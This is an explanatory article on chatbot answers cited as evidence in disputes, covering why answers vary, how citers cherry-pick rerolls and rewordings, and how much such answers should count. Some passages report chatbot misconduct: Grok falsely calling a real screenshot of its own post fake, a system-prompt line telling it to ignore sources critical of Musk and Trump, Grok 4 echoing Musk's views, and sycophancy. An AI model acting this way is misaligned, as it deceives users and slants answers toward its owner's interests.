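# Chatbot answers cited as authority in arguments: how they are selected and how much they persuade

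## What happens when someone cites a chatbot in an argument

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are programs that answer written questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. People mostly use chatbots in private, but they also cite the answers in arguments. They quote a chatbot to a colleague, post a picture of its answer on a forum, or ask it in a public thread who is right. This is common enough that someone has built a web page, Stop Citing AI's *But ChatGPT Said…*, to answer people who do it.

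Suppose two programmers are arguing on a forum about F# and C#, two programming languages from Microsoft, and one of them posts a screenshot in which a chatbot ranks F# above C#. Nobody else in the thread saw the conversation that produced it. The programmer who posts the screenshot is the citer, and the other is the opponent. Anyone who reads the exchange without having questioned the chatbot is an onlooker. The screenshot is a cited answer, meaning chatbot output that one person presents to others to support a claim.

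The chatbot is usually not part of the argument, so the opponent cannot question it about the conversation being cited. But the opponent can also ask a chatbot, and may well post a screenshot of an answer that ranks C# first. Onlookers then see two contradictory chatbot answers to a question that depends partly on taste and on what the programmer wants to build.

### Quotation, screenshot, link and live reply

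A quotation gives an onlooker the least evidence of what the chatbot said. The citer types or pastes the chatbot's words, and everyone else has to trust that a chatbot produced them and that the citer did not drop a qualifying sentence. The question is often missing too. An onlooker can still look up the facts that the quoted text relies on. That check works for every form of cited answer, regardless of who wrote the text.

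A screenshot also shows the chatbot's interface and sometimes the question, so it looks like a record. But the citer can crop out earlier messages, and anyone with an image editor can change the words. Asking the chatbot whether the screenshot is real doesn't help much. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted a reply about Musk's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if Musk had written it. Screenshots spread, and the post disappeared almost a day later. Grok then told a user, "The screenshot is fake," according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*.

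An onlooker can also ask the same system the same question. Curet (2022), in *Chemtrails are not real, no matter what Alexa says*, did this for the fact-checking site PolitiFact after a TikTok video suggested that Amazon's Alexa had confirmed a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails. Alexa gave a similar but not identical answer. Getting a similar answer makes a recording more believable, but failing to get one proves little, because the system may not repeat an answer even if it was cited honestly.

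Shared links guard against forgery. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users create a public page that displays a conversation, and its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents the feature as a replacement for the "old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots". A reader who confirms that the page is on ChatGPT's own domain can be fairly sure that ChatGPT produced the text.

How much else the link reveals depends on which button the citer pressed. Sharing from the top of the chat exposes every question and answer up to that moment, while sharing from a single response can limit the page to that response. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* adds some further limits:

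- Links are anonymous by default.
- A link from a personal account is a snapshot, so later messages do not appear unless the creator updates it.
- The creator can delete the link at any time.
- Only members of the same workspace can open a link from a company account.

Even a link to a full conversation doesn't show onlookers whether the person citing it asked the same question in other chats and disliked the answers.

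A live reply is public. On X, a user tags Grok's account in a thread and the answer appears there as a post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, contrast this with assistants on other platforms, most of which answer only the person who asked. The difference is shrinking, since Meta has begun testing a similar account on its platform Threads in five countries, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* With a live reply, onlookers can normally see who asked, when and in what words, and can post a rival question underneath.

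Parts of that record can disappear, however. *Grok Your Facts?*, from Deepfake Watch, a newsletter with ties to the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, describes a post in which Grok stated that it had publicly apologised to a right-wing influencer for listing him among accounts that spread fake news. The person who prompted this statement had deleted the question, so onlookers saw the statement without the question that led to it. Replies can disappear too, and Bobek and colleagues had to exclude from their collection every exchange whose question or reply they could no longer retrieve.

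### Why one question gets different answers

The most basic cause is chance. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model scores every candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ T), where T is a setting called temperature. Lowering T makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be drawn.

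Suppose the forum answer must now name a winner, "C#" has a score of 2 and "F#" a score of 1, and no other token has a real chance. At a temperature of 1, the software picks C# about 73% of the time and F# about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the split is roughly 88 to 12. The choice also affects the rest of the answer, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. An answer that has named F# will usually go on to give reasons for F#. Asking the same question again to get a new answer is called a reroll.

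Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token, the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from an AI company, traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1 gets 0.1.

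Such differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how the problem grows in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different result.

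Wording is the cause that a citer controls most easily. Some phrasings of a question presuppose their answer. Deepfake Watch tested this with the supposed apology, and Grok explained both why it had apologised to the influencer and why it had not, depending on which it was asked. A request can also state the desired conclusion outright. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) describes such an instruction to ChatGPT behind an expert witness's report.

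A milder hint may be enough, because language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the view a user has expressed or implied. A model computes its reply from the whole conversation, so the hint can come before the question. If someone complains about C# for ten messages and then asks neutrally which language is better, the complaints can still affect the answer, but a screenshot of the last exchange won't show them.

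Saved settings can have the same effect less directly. ChatGPT users can store "custom instructions" that apply to every chat, up to 1,500 characters on a free account and 5,000 on most paid ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that people who open a shared link will not see them. Users can also adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's replies sound. X's help pages say that the company may share a user's profile, posts and interests with xAI to personalise Grok's answers. A programmer who has forgotten saving a line about loving F# could ask a fair question, get a slanted answer and post it in good faith.

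The chatbot's maker adds its own instructions, called the system prompt, which the software places before the user's first message. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes one version for each current model in *System prompts* and states there that other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

A single line in such a prompt can bear directly on a dispute. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that a senior xAI engineer told them an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company had removed it. Users caught it because xAI left the prompt visible, but a published prompt may not match the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) pointed out that a sentence xAI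 later blamed for antisemitic replies appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

Some chatbot makers now write their system prompts with the expectation that people will cite the answers. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares two versions of Claude's prompt. A summary of the comparison on daily.dev, a site for programmers, lists a new protection against "yes/no screenshot attacks on contested topics". The worry is presumably that a user will press for a one-word answer to a disputed question and then post only that word.

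When a chatbot searches the web, its answer can draw on material that changes by the hour. Grok sometimes searches the web and X before it replies, but the user doesn't choose when. The results can affect its answer in odd ways. In July 2025 xAI admitted, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model looked for what the company or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. Newly published pages can also change an answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact puts neutrally worded questions to several chatbots just before it publishes an article, partly to learn how its own work affects the answers people get.

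Finally, companies replace the model, often under the same product name. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, 2025, days after xAI had rewritten the older model's instructions, according to PolitiFact. Observers told Scientific American (*Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*) that a new version was promoting fringe views on climate that earlier versions had not. An answer in a genuine screenshot can therefore be impossible to reproduce later.

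How often these causes reverse an answer rather than just reword it varies with the model and the question. When they do reverse it, they allow selective harvesting, in which the citer collects several answers by regenerating them or rephrasing the question, then shows only those that suit. Onlookers can't tell from the screenshot how many attempts the citer made.

### What the text adds and what the name adds

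A cited answer can influence an onlooker through its content or its source. Suppose the F# screenshot contains the argument that values in F# stay fixed unless the programmer specifies otherwise, which prevents a common kind of bug. An onlooker might find that convincing regardless of who wrote it. Others might respond only to the source. One might skip the argument and trust the answer, reasoning that a machine has read everything and has no stake in the dispute, while another might see the word "ChatGPT" and stop reading.

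*Just the Facts* (2026) covers conversations between an AI and people who believe conspiracy theories. In their comments, some participants credited the AI with new facts and clear logic. One participant whose belief had not changed wrote, "I have zero trust in AI."

To separate the two, experimenters use a source label, a statement of who or what wrote a text. They show everyone the same text, tell one group that a person wrote it and another that an AI did, and compare the groups. Any difference beyond chance must come from the label. Psychologists call it algorithm appreciation when people give advice more weight because they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm aversion when they give it less weight for that reason.

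Neither term describes whether a text persuades overall. Suppose an argument moves readers by 10 points on an opinion scale when it is attributed to a person and by 7 when it is attributed to a chatbot. The 3-point difference shows algorithm aversion, but the argument still persuades readers when it is attributed to a chatbot.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) points out that a dialogue can respond to a person's particular reasons for a belief, which a fixed fact-check cannot do. Our C# programmer, reading the F# screenshot, gets a fixed text that answers somebody else's question and does not address the programmer's own objections. It also comes from a rival who wants to win. The citer may have had the full conversation and been sincerely convinced by it, but the onlooker has not had it. An experiment on private dialogue therefore cannot by itself show how much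 a screenshot of one would persuade.

Researchers report the size of such effects in two main ways. The simpler is percentage points of attitude change. For example, people might rate the two languages from 0 (C# is far better) to 100 (F# is far better). If those who saw no screenshot average 50 and those who saw it average 55, the screenshot moved opinion by an average of 5 points. That average would be the same if everyone shifted by 5 points or if one reader in ten shifted by 50 and the rest didn't change.

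The other measure is the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If it is 25, the 5-point shift gives d = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who saw the screenshot would then score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the screenshot had no effect. If opinions had varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would give d = 0.5, a medium effect. Researchers can use d to compare experiments that use different scales, but they need the standard deviation to convert it back into points.

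## How much a cited answer should count: the theory of testimony and selected evidence

To judge whether a cited chatbot answer persuades people too much or too little, we need some idea of how much it should count. Philosophers have long asked how much an expert's word should count, and economists have studied how to weigh evidence selected by an interested party. Both questions apply to a cited answer.

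### An appeal to an expert, with a chatbot in the expert's place

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, treated the appeal to an expert as a pattern of argument with two premises. In the version in *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton 2014), the premises are that a source is an expert in the field that contains a claim and that the source asserts the claim. The conclusion is that the claim is true. The pattern is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion stands only until someone gives a good reason to doubt it. The conclusion lapses if the citer can't adequately answer an opponent's relevant question, but a good answer strengthens the argument.

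Walton knew that experts are often wrong. He discusses the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who argued in 2013 that an expert's word gives weak support at best, because experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton's response was to question each appeal rather than trust or dismiss experts wholesale. He wrote his six critical questions for human experts, but all of them apply to the F# screenshot:

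- **How credible is the source?** "ChatGPT" is a product name that covers many models of varying quality, so the citer has to say which one answered. Walton complains about arguments that credit unnamed experts, and "I asked AI" has the same fault.
- **Is it an expert in this field?** A human expert has a field and usually some credential in it. A chatbot answers questions about compilers, tax law and back pain in the same confident style. The nearest substitute for a credential is a record of how often the model gets this kind of question right.
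- **What did it assert that implies the claim?** Onlookers need the exact words and the question. "F# is a good choice for data work" does not imply that F# beats C#.
- **Is it personally reliable?** Walton divides this into whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. With a chatbot, bias can come from the user as well as from the maker.
- **Do other experts agree?** Other models and human specialists both count here. A chatbot may also disagree with itself when somebody asks again.
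- **Does the assertion rest on evidence?** A chatbot will supply reasons for whichever answer it gives, so a source that onlookers can open and read is worth more.

Walton borrows the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between a rebutter, which is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutter, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If an object looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have lost your reason for calling it red, though it may still be red. An opposing screenshot that ranks C# first is a rebutter. Learning that the citer asked five times and discarded four answers is closer to an undercutter, at least until somebody sees those answers.

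Walton notes that some critical questions defeat an argument just by being asked, while others need supporting evidence. An onlooker who suspects that the citer picked a favorable answer from several can't produce the discarded ones, because only the citer saw them, so it seems fair to ask the citer to account for them. Social pressure discourages such questions, though. Walton describes a halo effect around an authority's words, which a clever arguer can exploit by making doubters look presumptuous.

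None of Walton's six questions covers how many experts the citer consulted before finding this one. This omission matters more with chatbots, because people can also look for a human expert who agrees with them, but that takes time and money, while regenerating a chatbot's answer takes seconds.

### Whether a machine can testify

Walton's pattern also depends on the source asserting something, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can. This matters because a person's word normally comes with a kind of guarantee. If Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she answers for it, and Sam can blame her if the door is locked. Sam's thermometer gives no such guarantee when it shows 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, use this contrast to explain the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's view that someone who relies on an instrument has only their own grounds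 for doing so, such as its track record or the maker's reputation.

Defenders of machine testimony start from unusual cases of human testimony. Jennifer Lackey holds that only persons testify, but that they need not believe what they say. A creationist teacher, for example, can pass on the theory of evolution to a class. Billy Wheeler asks why a machine that believes nothing could not do the same. Christopher Green compares a belief the hearer gets from a person with one the hearer gets from a machine. If the two have the same content and standing, come from the same mental ability and feel the same to the hearer, he sees no reason to call only one of them testimonial.

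Freiman and Miller answer the point about guarantees with an example. A policeman on patrol wonders how his wife is. A paperboy relays the question to a woman, who shouts it to a neighbour, who shouts it to the wife, and her answer, "fine", comes back the same way. The paperboy vouches only for passing the message on accurately, yet the policeman learns from him that his wife is fine.

A citer who writes "I'm only telling you what ChatGPT said" claims to be passing on an answer without being responsible for its content. That defence is reasonable if the citer asked once and copied the answer faithfully, but it fails if they collected five answers and posted the most convenient one.

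Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, quasi-testimony. A machine's words qualify if its designers built it to produce them in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony, and if the words conform to a standard like the one that would apply to a human speaker in the same setting. Their typical example is an automated airport gate announcement. Some of the differences they list between machines and people are now out of date. In 2020 they wrote that machine assertions followed a script, stayed within one context and were never playful, none of which is true of current chatbots. Their observation that machines make different kinds of errors from people applies better today. They mention a driver whose card was automatically charged $81 billion for a tank of petrol, a mistake no human cashier would make.

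Philip Nickel argues that a machine can be insincere if its designer deliberately programs it to depart from the truth for some other purpose. For example, a call centre's recording may tell you that you are third in line because the designers think this will stop you hanging up. Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump looks like a similar case, even though the company blamed a single employee.

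Freiman (2024) proposed the term "AI-testimony" for what chatbots produce. To qualify, the output must be a statement that could be true or false, a system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and it must seem to the recipient like a human's statement. A private chat can meet these conditions, but a screenshot in a public thread arguably does not, because another human chose and delivered it.

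Other writers care less about the category than about who takes responsibility for the claim. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that anyone who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it. On either view, the F# screenshot should count for more if the programmer who posts it adds "and I'd say the same" and accepts the embarrassment if it is wrong.

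Even that may not make it as good as the programmer's own words. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) compares an email that a respected colleague wrote with one that a language model generated and the colleague merely approved. The first is evidence that the colleague worked to find the right words, while the second is evidence only of "passive after-the-fact assent". A careful person's effort makes the reasoning more likely to be sound, so a reader who can't check the reasoning may sensibly take that effort into account.

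Philosophers also disagree about epistemic authorities, meaning those whose judgement on a subject gives others a reason to defer. Some think this judgement should replace a person's own reasons, and others think it should be added to them as evidence. Rico Hauswald (2025) argues that philosophers should revise the standard account of authority so that it can include language models. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, disagrees. He objects that the models cannot take responsibility for what they produce, and that they produce bullshit, a technical term in philosophy for speech made without concern for whether it is true.

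Hauswald replied by asking why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. Mizrahi (2026), in *No Such Thing as Reliable Bullshit Machines*, answers that there could not be any if bullshitting is not a reliable way of arriving at truths. The argument depends mostly on that condition. A thermometer tracks the temperature without having any concern for it. People can test whether a particular chatbot tracks the truth about programming languages, whatever they call its output.

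Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue instead that expertise requires understanding. They say AI systems lack both the understanding and the intellectual abilities that an expert needs, however accurate their predictions. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, this includes large language models, which can have only weak authority in certain contexts. But the three allow that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. A programmer who knows both languages and has checked the F# answer might qualify, but someone who pasted it in without following the argument would not.

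### What one answer is worth

Onlookers don't need to settle any of this before they can use a cited answer as evidence. They need to know how much more likely they would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. That comparison is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses it like this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

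Suppose one of the two programmers now claims that the F# compiler will reject a certain piece of code, a question with a definite answer. Assume the chatbot endorses such a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. These rates are made up, and real ones vary with the model and the question. An onlooker who knows nothing about compilers starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If the citer asked once and would have posted any answer, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.30 = 2.67. It raises the odds to 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%.

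The onlooker's initial belief also matters. Someone who knew F# and gave the claim only a 10% chance would raise that to about 23% after seeing the same screenshot.

Now suppose the citer asks up to five times and posts the first endorsement that appears. The onlooker sees the same screenshot, but it now shows only that at least one of five attempts would succeed. If the claim is true, all five fail with probability 0.2⁵, so the citer gets an endorsement 99.97% of the time. If it is false, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, and the citer still gets one 83.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.20, so the onlooker's confidence in the claim should rise from 50% to only 55%.

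| Most times the citer will ask | Endorsement found if the claim is true | Endorsement found if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 1.88 | 65% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 65.7% | 1.51 | 60% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 83.2% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.2% | 1.03 | 51% |

The weight of a cited answer depends on how many times the citer was prepared to ask. If a citer would have asked up to five times but got a supporting answer on the first attempt, the screenshot has a likelihood ratio of 1.20, because five attempts would very probably have produced a supporting answer even if the claim were false.

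Rephrasing a question can weaken the evidence as much as asking it repeatedly, even if the rephrased question is asked only once. If a leading question gets an endorsement 95% of the time when the claim is true and 85% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.12, and an endorsement raises belief from 50% to only 53%. An honest count of how many times the chatbot was asked doesn't help onlookers unless they can also see the question.

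### Why many honest rerolls do not settle the matter

The table assumes that the answers are independent draws, meaning that the chance of an endorsement each time depends only on whether the claim is true, not on the other answers. If that were right, rerolling and reporting every answer would be a very good way to find the truth. Five endorsements out of five would have a likelihood ratio of 2.67⁵, or about 135, and would raise an onlooker's confidence in the claim from 50% to 99%.

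But the answers come from one model with one set of training data. If the model learned something false about F#, it will probably repeat the mistake when someone asks again. Many rerolls show the model's leaning, the answer it gives most often, but not whether that answer is right.

Suppose the model's usual answer is right for 85% of true claims of this kind and 85% of false ones. Someone who asked about a claim a thousand times would know the usual answer for certain, but the likelihood ratio would still be only 0.85 ÷ 0.15, about 5.7. That raises a 50% belief to 85%, and further rerolls can't raise it any higher.

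Suppose the model endorses a claim in about 91% of askings when it leans towards the claim and 19% when it leans against it. Averaged over right and wrong leanings, it then endorses a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 30%, as before. One honest asking still gives a likelihood ratio of 2.67, but repeated askings give much weaker evidence than independent ones. The next table shows how confident an onlooker who starts at 50% should be after seeing all five answers.

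| Endorsements out of five | Belief if answers are independent | Belief if the model has a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 84% |
| 3 | 61% | 56% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 15% |

A leaning also makes harvesting slightly harder, because a citer whose model leans against their claim may get no endorsement in five attempts. Under these assumptions, a single harvested endorsement is worth 1.34 instead of 1.20, and belief reaches 57%. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, rerolling would be useless, and a dishonest citer would have to reword the question.

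The same arithmetic applies when two people each ask the same model once and both post an endorsement. If the two answers were independent, their combined ratio would be 2.67 × 2.67, or 7.1. Because they share the model's leaning, the ratio is 4.5, so the second person adds a factor of only 1.7. Even a hundred people posting the same chatbot's verdict would not raise an onlooker's confidence above 85%.

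Answering Walton's question about whether other experts agree therefore requires a different expert. Freiman and Miller describe how metrologists produce standard time from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, since every clock ticks at a slightly different pace. Reading one clock a hundred times would not show that it ran slow. The F# documentation would be a better check than another company's model, which would in turn be better than asking the same model again, though models trained on much of the same text can share mistakes.

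The 85% figure is the least certain part of this calculation. It has to describe questions like the one in dispute, and people rarely argue about questions that are easy to answer. The ceiling would be 1.5 if the model's leaning were right on only 60% of the questions that start arguments, and 19 if it were right on 95% of them.

### When sceptical readers force disclosure

Onlookers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a citer leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) applied this idea to a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and wants to sell as much as possible. The salesman can be vague or withhold data but cannot lie. Milgrom proved that, if the buyer can detect any withholding, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

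Suppose everyone knows that a person citing a chatbot asked it five times, and the citer can prove what each answer was. A citer with five endorsements will show all five. Anyone who shows fewer must have four at most, so a citer with four shows all the answers to avoid looking like someone with three. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues through three, two and one, until only a citer with no endorsements has nothing to gain by showing the answers.

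Milgrom's own, shorter proof starts from the fact that the salesman could always report the data exactly. He will therefore choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the exact data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so any overestimates must be balanced by underestimates. Since vague reports never make the buyer too pessimistic, they can't make the buyer too optimistic either.

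Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the observations. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Much the same happens when a thread has room for one screenshot and onlookers know that the citer asked five times. They aren't fooled, but they learn little, as the ratio of 1.20 shows.

All of this depends on onlookers knowing how many answers there were. Milgrom pointed out that his result assumes the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a variant in which the number of observations is random and impossible to verify, but he did not work it out.

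*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises a 1985 result by Dye for a sender who may or may not have a single piece of evidence. Senders show good evidence but keep quiet about bad evidence, which makes them look the same as senders who have none.

Suppose half the people who make claims about F# have asked a chatbot once, and that they post the answer only if it supports them. Under the 80% and 30% rates, someone who admits to an unfavourable answer should lower an onlooker's confidence in the claim from 50% to 22%. Someone who posts nothing should lower it only to 41%, because they may never have asked. A person with an unfavourable answer therefore does better to keep quiet, so unravelling never starts.

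In Gao's model, senders have a great deal of data and can drop any observations. Readers see how much data a sender submits but not how much the sender started with. The sender's best strategy is to imitate someone with a better case by submitting a sample that looks like that person's complete data.

A citer could do this with a chatbot. If the claim is false and the answers are independent, asking twenty times will produce about six endorsements. The citer can post four of them with one dissenting answer and write, "I asked five times and four said yes." Someone who honestly asked five times about a true claim would typically get the same result. Including a dissenting answer makes the citer look candid but proves nothing. Getting four endorsements takes about thirteen askings if the claim is false and five if it is true, but with a chatbot the extra eight take only a few minutes.

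Gao finds that people with a good case and little data lose out, because readers still suspect them even though they disclose everything, while people with a bad case and plenty of data benefit. In the compiler example, suppose half of all citers ask once and post whatever they get, and the other half ask up to five times. An onlooker who can't tell them apart should treat any endorsement as having a ratio of 1.59 and move to 61%. If the onlooker could tell them apart, an endorsement would justify 73% from someone who asked once and 55% from someone who asked up to five times. In Gao's model, more uncertainty about how much data senders have allows more people with a bad case to pass for people with little data, and the problem fades as that uncertainty disappears.

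Selection sometimes helps the reader. Gao notes that Di Tillio and co-authors, in 2021, and Fishman and Hagerty before them found conditions under which it is better to let the informed party choose which observations to show. In a made-up example, a programmer asks a chatbot to find a security hole in some code. Each attempt has a 30% chance of finding a hole if one exists, and a 1% chance of raising a convincing false alarm if none does. An onlooker who starts out thinking a hole is 50% likely and sees the result of one attempt will judge correctly about 65% of the time. If the programmer tries five times and shows any hole the chatbot reports, the onlooker will be right about 89% of the time. With the original rates of 80% and 30%, the same change lowers the onlooker's accuracy from 75% to 58%.

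Searching for evidence is useful when you are looking for something that others can check and that rarely turns up unless it is real. If a chatbot often says yes to false claims, searching for a "yes" from it is not useful, because a false claim can easily produce one.

### What a citer could disclose

A citer who wants full credit for an honest answer has to address both how many times they asked and how they worded the question. The most useful things to disclose are the exact question, the model's name, any earlier messages or saved instructions, the number of times they asked and every answer. Some judges who consulted a chatbot have reported repeating the query. In the example with a leaning, an onlooker's confidence reaches 84% if the citer shows that four of five answers agreed, but 57% if the citer presents a single endorsement and might have asked five times.

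Onlookers can't verify how many times the citer asked the question, even from a shared link. The citer can do better by announcing in the thread beforehand the question, the model and how many times they will ask, and then posting every answer. They might still have tested different wordings in private and chosen one that gave the answer they wanted. Letting the opponent write the question removes most of that advantage.

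Onlookers can also collect the data themselves, which Milgrom's buyer cannot do. Anyone with the exact wording of the question and access to the same model and settings can ask it five times and see whether "four out of five" looks plausible.

A citer can also avoid relying on the chatbot's authority. In the dispute about the compiler, the programmer could run the code and post the error message.

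## How people get the answer they want from a chatbot

The compiler example used invented rates to show how harvesting weakens a cited answer. How much citers can harvest in practice depends on how easily chatbots change their answers. Researchers have measured how often answers change by repeating questions, rewording them and arguing with the replies. They have also studied the people who ask, some of whom slant their questions without noticing.

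### Asking the same question again

Court cases are useful for this because one side has to win, and in a hard case both sides have good arguments. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so other models would not recognise it. They then asked three models each question 20 times in the same words, with the temperature set to zero and the other settings chosen to reduce variation.

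The researchers counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party as the winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so they tested that model separately on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28%).

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found nothing unsound in any of them, so an opponent would not find a mistake in either answer. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. One case about commercial speech depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the answers upheld the restriction only when they concluded that it did not.

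Getting the rarer answer can take many attempts, though. On many questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave only one or two answers out of 20 that differed from the rest. If the tenant wins in one of every 20 answers, someone who wants to cite that answer has a 23% chance of getting it within five attempts and a 64% chance within 20. If the tenant wins in six of every 20, the chance within five attempts is 83%.

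Switching to another chatbot may be quicker. The models were unstable on largely different questions, and the correlation between any two models' stability was below 0.2. But agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence that their answer is correct. The three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers and with the actual court on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have agreed because the summaries tilted each question one way, or because the models learned from similar legal texts.

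These rates are for questions that divided professional judges, and easier questions would presumably produce fewer reversals. But chat apps rarely run at a temperature of zero, so the same models' answers would probably have varied more in an app.

Chatbots can also give varying replies to questions that contain a false or unproven assumption. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on 882 loaded questions about German political parties, asking each question three times. One question assumed that the far-right AfD wants to give the European police agency more powers. A Llama model gave more than one type of reply to 676 of the questions (77%). Another model, BLOOMZ, did so for only 0.34%, because it nearly always gave an imprecise answer.

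### Changing the wording

American judges often ask how ordinary people would understand a word in a contract or a law. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has put such questions to chatbots, including what "landscaping" means in an insurance dispute. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 short scenarios about insurance claims to test whether small changes in the question change the answers. In an example based on Newsom's case, a contractor with insurance for his landscaping work installs an in-ground trampoline, and a child is later hurt on it. The question is whether the policy covers him.

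They asked about each scenario in nine ways, keeping the facts and the policy the same. They asked whether John was covered, "yes or no" in one version and "no or yes" in another. In others, they asked whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was. Two more versions offered the answers as options A and B, in either order.

Testing 15 models on 138 scenarios gave 2,070 combinations, and in all but nine of these the model gave both answers across the nine wordings. This overstates how inconsistent chatbots are, because most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and some gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario. A model that says "yes" to everything will say both that John is covered and that he is not, so it always counts as inconsistent. Four of the wordings, three of which involve disagreement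 or a "not", produced two-thirds of the inconsistent answers, and some of those were probably misreadings of the question. Even without these four wordings, a model gave the same answer to the other five in only a third of cases.

GPT-4, the only commercial system in the test, did much better. It gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings on 68 of the 138 scenarios. By the published counts, a wording picked at random would have produced its less common answer about 18% of the time. That is tolerable for someone who asks once and honestly wants to know. It is much less reassuring for an onlooker, because anyone willing to try all nine wordings could have obtained an answer for either side in 133 of the 138 scenarios (96%).

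Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping" and warn that people with a stake in the outcome could do it, though they did not observe anyone doing it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises the same worry about lawyers and judges, and compares it with picking whichever dictionary has the most convenient definition. Prompt shopping is somewhat harder to check, because an opponent can look up the word in the limited number of other dictionaries but can't try every possible prompt.

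An onlooker who wants to test a suspicious answer should probably start by asking a simple yes-or-no question. Of the nine wordings, that one was the least likely to produce an outlying answer, and with GPT-4 it also came closest to the opinions of people who had judged the same scenarios. Still, GPT-4's scores predicted the majority opinion on only 83% of the scenarios, even after the researchers had used the human answers to choose the best cut-off. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bath with paint and the bath cracks. GPT-4 strongly favoured the view that her insurance policy against escaping water covered the damage, but only 17% of people agreed.

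### One claim, from question to screenshot

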